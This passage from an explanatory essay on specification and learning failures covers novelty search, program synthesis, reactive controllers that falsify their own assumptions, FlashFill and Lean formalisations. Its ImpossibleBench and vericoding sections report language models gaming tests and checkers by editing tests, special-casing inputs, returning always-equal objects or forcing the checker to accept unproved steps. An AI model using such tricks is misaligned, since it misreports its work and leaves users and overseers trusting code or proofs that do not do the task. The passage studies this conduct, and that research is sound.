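If natural selection maximises nothing, it has no written objective, and neither half of the split applies to it. Grafen's "as if" does not supply a written objective. An objective that biologists infer from how organisms behave is closer to what Ortega and colleagues call the revealed specification, which describes the result. Biologists therefore cannot use it as independent evidence that the organisms fell short.

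### Searching for novelty

Artificial evolution can also do without a target. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, which selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. A common version scores a candidate x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours found so far, μ₁ to μ_k:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

Suppose that robots explore a corridor, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops, and k = 2. Earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres from the start. A robot that stops at 10 metres is 7 and 8 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 7.5. A second robot that stops at the same place scores 3.5, and a third scores 0.

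All three robots behave identically, so the score cannot measure how good the finished robot is. A designer may still want a robot that reaches the end of the corridor, and can check whether any robot does. If none does, that is a specification failure by definition, because the written objective did not include reaching the end. A learning failure would mean that the search stopped finding new behaviour, which is a fault of the population rather than of any individual robot.

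Novelty search is nevertheless useful for reaching particular goals. In a maze, scoring robots by their distance from the exit can trap them in a dead end close to it, while scoring them by how new their stopping places are keeps the search exploring. The written objective then produces what the designers want even though it differs from their intent, as in Turner's comparison with a sculptor's chisel. The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows some of this approach by keeping weaker agents in its archive. Its best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

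Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures together, had no scoring formula. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* describes how users picked whichever images interested them, and faces, animals and skulls gradually emerged. A user who branched from a picture because it looked interesting, and ended up with a skull, had set no objective beforehand that the skull could fail to meet. In a 2026 study by Sakana AI and researchers from MIT and New York University, AI agents chose the images instead.

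## Does a formal specification leave only specification failures?

Program synthesis means building a program automatically from a description of what it should do. GenProg and AlphaEvolve use tests to evaluate programs, and those tests cover only some inputs. Other tools start from a formal specification that covers every input and return a program only with a proof that it meets the specification. These tools should be the most likely to eliminate learning failures.

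### Synthesising a small function

Suppose the designers again want |x|, this time for every integer x. They write the specification

y ≥ 0 and (y = x or y = −x)

Deductive synthesis treats this as the theorem that for every x, there is a y that satisfies the condition. The proof has to show how to find y, and the synthesiser turns that method into code.

1. Try y = x. This satisfies the part in brackets, and y ≥ 0 holds whenever x ≥ 0.
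2. For the remaining inputs, where x < 0, try y = −x. This also satisfies the part in brackets, and −x is positive because x is negative.
3. The two cases cover every integer, so the proof is complete. The program is "if x ≥ 0, return x, and otherwise return −x".

Counterexample-guided synthesis reaches the same program by guessing and checking. One component proposes a program that is right on a few test inputs. A checker then looks for an input on which the program breaks the specification and adds it to the tests. Suppose the synthesiser tries x, −x and x² before programs containing an "if", and starts with the single test input 1.

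| Round | Test inputs | Proposed program | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | x | −1 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | x² | 2 |
| 3 | 1, −1, 2 | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise −x | none |

A learner that saw only the inputs 0, 1 and 2 also learned x, and its designers needed a source of new, correct examples with negative inputs. Here the checker provides those examples.

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the specification S. With a sound checker, S ⊑ P holds for every program P the synthesiser returns. Because refinement is transitive, P can disappoint its designers only if S doesn't capture their intent, perhaps because S relies on a false assumption about the world.

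The synthesiser may also return nothing. If it could express only x, −x and x², it would have run out of candidates in round 3. That is a shortfall on the learning side, but a fairly safe one, because there is no program to run.

A specification that is too weak can let the synthesiser produce a wrong program with a valid proof. For example, if the designers forget the part in brackets, "return 0" satisfies the specification. When the specification is too strict, the synthesiser tends to produce no program. If the designers write y > 0 instead of y ≥ 0, it finds nothing because no program works for x = 0.

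### The robot that blocks the door

A robot's controller runs indefinitely and responds to its surroundings. Reactive synthesis builds such controllers from specifications in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "again and again". The specifications usually have the form

A → G

where A is an assumption about the environment and G is what the controller must guarantee. The formula is true whenever G is true, but it is also true whenever A is false.

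Suppose a robot has to deliver parcels to a room whose door it can't open. The door opens by itself from time to time, so the designers write "if the door opens again and again, the robot delivers again and again".

| Controller | Door keeps opening (A) | Robot keeps delivering (G) | A → G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enters when the door opens | yes | yes | true |
| Waits in the corridor | yes | no | false |
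| Parks against the door | no | no | true |

A synthesiser may return the controller that parks against the door, with a correct proof.

Real synthesis tools can satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a maze of six cells. The first must keep visiting two corners, and the specification assumes that the second will keep visiting the other two. A synthesis tool, slugs, produced a controller for the first robot that waits for the second to leave one of its corners, moves into that corner and stays there forever. The second robot can then no longer do what the specification assumes, so the specification no longer requires the first to visit its own corners. The same loophole could be dangerous in an aircraft. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer,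 2015) considers a system that smooths a flight by adding small forces to the pilot's, on the assumption that the pilot's inputs stay well behaved. The system could meet its specification by adding forces that provoke the pilot into breaking this assumption.

These are specification failures because the controllers meet A → G. They also involve a false assumption, but they differ from the accident on the wet runway in Warsaw. The software there had no effect on the weather, whereas the robot caused the door to stop opening. Morgan's contracts avoid this problem because a precondition describes the starting state, which the program cannot influence.

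### How to keep the door open

If the specification required both A and G, the robot couldn't guarantee meeting it, because it can't make the door open. If the designers notice the loophole, they could instead weaken the assumption to "if the robot keeps leaving the doorway clear, the door opens again and again". Parking against the door then no longer makes the assumption false, so a robot that parks there and delivers nothing breaks the specification.

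Majumdar and colleagues add a general condition instead. At every moment, the environment must still have some way to satisfy the assumptions about repeated events. Parking against the door forever violates this condition, whatever the door is for. Their algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the standard algorithm's. However, checking the condition requires comparing a controller's possible futures, so no requirement on single runs can express it. As with the program that leaked a secret bit, removing some permitted runs can violate the condition, so an ordinary refinement step could block the door again.

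Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer rank controllers by how far they cooperate with the environment. The best ones ensure both A and G without help. Others ensure G whenever A holds, and always leave the environment a chance to satisfy A. If that is impossible too, a controller can still keep open some course of events in which both hold. Their method builds a controller at the highest level the specification allows.

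Assumptions can also fail without the controller causing the failure, and A → G is then just as unhelpful. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, imagine a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system may stop serving planes altogether without violating its specification, though its designers would much prefer it to respond a little more slowly. The paper reviews the remedies available at the time and concludes that each falls short in at least one respect.

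### Assumptions added to get an answer

Designers often discover they need an assumption when the synthesiser reports that no controller exists. They then add assumptions until it finds one. This can give them a bad controller, whereas having none was harmless.

*Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean dirty rooms but never while the cat is in them. No controller can guarantee this, because the cat might stay in a dirty room forever. Adding the assumption that the cat eventually leaves produces a controller, but that controller ends the run at its first move, before the cat has time to leave. The assumption is then false, so the robot meets its specification without cleaning anything.

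An added assumption can also be false. In *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), the researchers assumed that the forklift's distance sensor would detect no obstacle after a turn. They found nothing wrong when they inspected the synthesised controller, but the real forklift drove into a corner, turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns more generally that designers may write assumptions to make synthesis succeed rather than to describe the environment faithfully.

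### Programming by example

Many users can't write a formal specification. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that grew out of research by Sumit Gulwani, writes small text-processing programs from examples. If a user has a column of full names and types "Lovelace" beside "Ada Lovelace", several programs fit that example.

| Program | Result for "Gabriel García Márquez" |
| --- | --- |
| The last word | Márquez |
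| The second word | García |
| Everything after the first space | García Márquez |
| The fixed text "Lovelace" | Lovelace |

A sound checker would accept all four programs, because they all agree with the example. FlashFill therefore has to rank them, and its ranking is an inductive bias that its developers chose. A preference for simple programs isn't enough to settle the order, since the one that returns fixed text is arguably the simplest.

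If FlashFill returns "Márquez" and the user wanted "García Márquez", this is a specification failure under refinement, because the example is a partial specification that allows both. The user could prevent it by giving a second example, or the developers could by changing the ranking. A tool can also show the user a name on which the leading candidate programs disagree and ask for the right result, in which case the user does the job that the checker did for |x|.

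### When the tests contradict the instructions

Language models can write much larger programs than these methods can, but developers mostly check the results with tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models exploit such tests. They changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written description, either by altering one expected result or by adding a test that conflicts with an existing one. They told the models to put the description first and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by violating its instructions.

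GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9% of the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, which are smaller, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others treated the test inputs as special cases, counted how many times a test had called the function, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything.

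This experiment avoids an ambiguity in AlphaEvolve's tiling problem, where the prompt covered every grid size but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. Here the instructions state which text has priority. If those instructions are the written objective, a model that cheats has failed to meet it. We still can't tell whether it cheats because it was rewarded for passing tests during training.

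How often the models cheated depended heavily on the prompt. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, the loosest prompt asked for a function that follows the description and passes all tests, which is an infeasible specification, and GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. They cheated equally often when the prompt asked only for a function that follows the description, so the impossible request doesn't explain the cheating. When the strictest prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

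Letting models request human intervention instead of submitting an answer also reduced cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option to SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks.

### Correct proofs for the wrong task

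A formal specification removes the benefit of treating test inputs as special cases, because the proof has to cover every input. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs and machine-checkable proofs from formal specifications. They used three languages and gave each of nine models a few attempts per task.

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model |
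| --- | --- |
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

On the remaining tasks, the models produced no program that passed the checks. Bursuc and colleagues also had to block ways of cheating the checker, such as inserting a command that makes it accept an unproved step or replacing the required result with "true".

They then inspected a random sample of the successes. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were mistranslated from another language. So roughly a quarter of the proofs were for a different task from the one intended. Models are improving quickly at this work. On an older benchmark, where the model is given the program and only has to write the proof, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. If the specifications don't improve too, better models will replace many of today's failures with programs proved correct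 for the wrong task.

Language models can also help write the specifications. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model first splits a description into small requirements, such as the rule for breaking ties in "find the most frequent element". The model then writes test cases for each requirement, including wrong answers that the specification should reject, and Lean tries to prove that the specification classifies each case correctly. In the paper's example, the draft specification accepted 2 as the answer for [1, 2], although the tie rule excludes it. Because the failed case was linked to that requirement, the model could repair one clause and leave the others alone.

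With Claude Opus 4.5, this method scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications, and it beat simpler methods by up to 31.8 percentage points across several models. It compares the specification with tests whose expected answers come from a reference program, which a language model may also have written. If the model misreads the description the same way each time, the requirements, tests and specification could all agree and still be wrong.

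### Formal statements that miss the question

Mathematics has an unusually clean version of the problem. In Lean, the statement of a theorem acts as the specification, and the proof acts as the program that must meet it. The intent is the question mathematicians wanted to answer.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The mistake does little harm because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Lean files can also be about something else. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

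*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, shows how often such mistakes occur. Its contributors have fixed 291 statements that didn't capture the intended mathematics, and an audit of 100 statements found at least 14 more. Seven differed slightly from the intended meaning but were at least as hard to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were too weak. Automated provers help find these mistakes, because a surprisingly easy proof or disproof often means the statement is misstated.

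Erdős problem 124 shows how a weak statement can arise before anyone writes it in Lean. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of their powers, using each power of each base at most once. It asks the same for any set of bases d in which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, as they do here (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1).

If the sums may use 1, the zeroth power of each base, the answer is quite easy. List the powers in order:

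1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

A known result, Brown's criterion, guarantees that every positive whole number is such a sum if the list starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the total of those before it. To check this, let N be the next number in the list. For a base d, the powers already listed add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵉ is the first power not yet listed. Since dᵉ is at least N, the total over all bases is at least

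(N − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = N − 1

so N is at most one more than the total. In the harder version, the sums may not use 1. The list then starts with 3, and the argument fails at its first step.

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Harmonic's AI system Aristotle, which found and checked a proof of the easier version within hours. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that without it the problem follows from Brown's criterion. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website cataloguing Erdős's problems, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source.

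If the intent is the question Erdős wrote there, nothing went wrong. If it is the harder question he probably had in mind, the specification failed because of his own wording. *Formal Conjectures* classifies such cases separately from translation errors. The Lean statement also contained a translation error, an unintended extra hypothesis that weakened the theorem further, but this didn't matter because Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis.

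### What Lean settled about the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. No one could read that much code in a day, but people could read the statement of the hypothesis. In Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, it amounts to saying that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, where ζ is the zeta function, has real part ½ unless s is 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on.

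Without the exception for −2, −4 and so on, the statement would be false and no proof could exist. If it covered only values of s with imaginary part between −100 and 100, it would be true but far weaker, and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day, and their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they had ruled this out. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so nobody had written it to suit the proof. Community members put that statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

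The proof itself needed different checks, because a Lean proof can rest on added axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and one of these could assert the result. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

The checker's soundness was a more serious concern than usual. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the small program that checks Lean proofs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to avoid writing the real proof. He had not seen an AI do this without being asked, but he still built a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Con-leche, Lean's own checker and several others written in different programming languages all accepted Alpöge's proof.

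These checks rule out a learning failure about as firmly as anyone can. The specification is also unusually safe, because many people had read it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that Alpöge's release also contains three statements of its own about related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Computers checked those proofs in the same way, but the statements lacked Mathlib's long history of review.

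Large definitions make such review harder. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, such as a missing group, but weaker evidence against mistakes that make it too easy to prove.

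### Can designers finish the specification first?

Everything so far assumes that people can write the specification before they build the system. In *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argue that they can't. Physical limits can force designers to change a specification once they choose how to build the system, and they rarely foresee everything it implies.

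Their example is a machine that sorts packages. The packages slide down branching pipes, and switches steer each one to its bin. The obvious specification is that every package reaches the right bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and the machine can't safely move a switch while a package is inside it. If two packages for different bins arrive too close together, the second has to follow the first. The specification must therefore allow some packages to reach the wrong bin, and require the machine to report them.

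The new specification does not refine the original, because it permits behavior that the original forbids. The designers need it only because they chose an implementation in which packages slide. A machine that carried one package at a time might have met the original specification, but more slowly. So a lost package counts as a learning failure under the original specification but not as a failure under the revised one.

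Defenders of refinement can accept much of this. Morgan's theory already has a name for a contract that no program can meet, and designers who try to refine such a contract will get stuck and learn that they need to renegotiate it. In Jackson and Zave's model, the speed of the packages is one of the assumptions about the world, and no machine specification can satisfy the original requirement under those assumptions. Jacquot and Mashkoor recommend validating every intermediate version with its users, so they expect to learn about the intent along the way.

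Refinement does not require specification and code to be completely separate either. As Absar notes, both belong to the same mathematical space, so a half-finished design can contain some of each. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) uses this to design computer chips. A language model proposes each design decision, and a checker applies it only if the result refines the previous version. If the design reaches a dead end, the system goes back and tries another decision. It records every step, so an engineer can trace each line of the finished design back to the requirement behind it. That record should also make it easier to see what needs redoing when a requirement changes.

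Their own example shows why the first contract must still be written carefully. A circuit must find the greatest common divisor of two numbers in its registers, and the contract requires this divisor to stay the same while the circuit changes the numbers. Once the numbers are equal, either one is the answer. To keep the example short, Li and colleagues left out the requirement that the numbers eventually become equal, and proved separately that they do. A circuit that never changed either number would meet this contract, so the separate proof is needed to rule it out.

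Swartout and Balzer's objection is strongest against the idea that designers should write the specification once and then leave it alone. A finished system can still be compared with a finished specification, but the history of the specification now matters too. The designers of the package router had a reason for permitting lost packages that they could explain to the people waiting for the packages. If they had rewritten the specification to match whatever their machine did, any machine would have passed, and every complaint would have been a specification failure.
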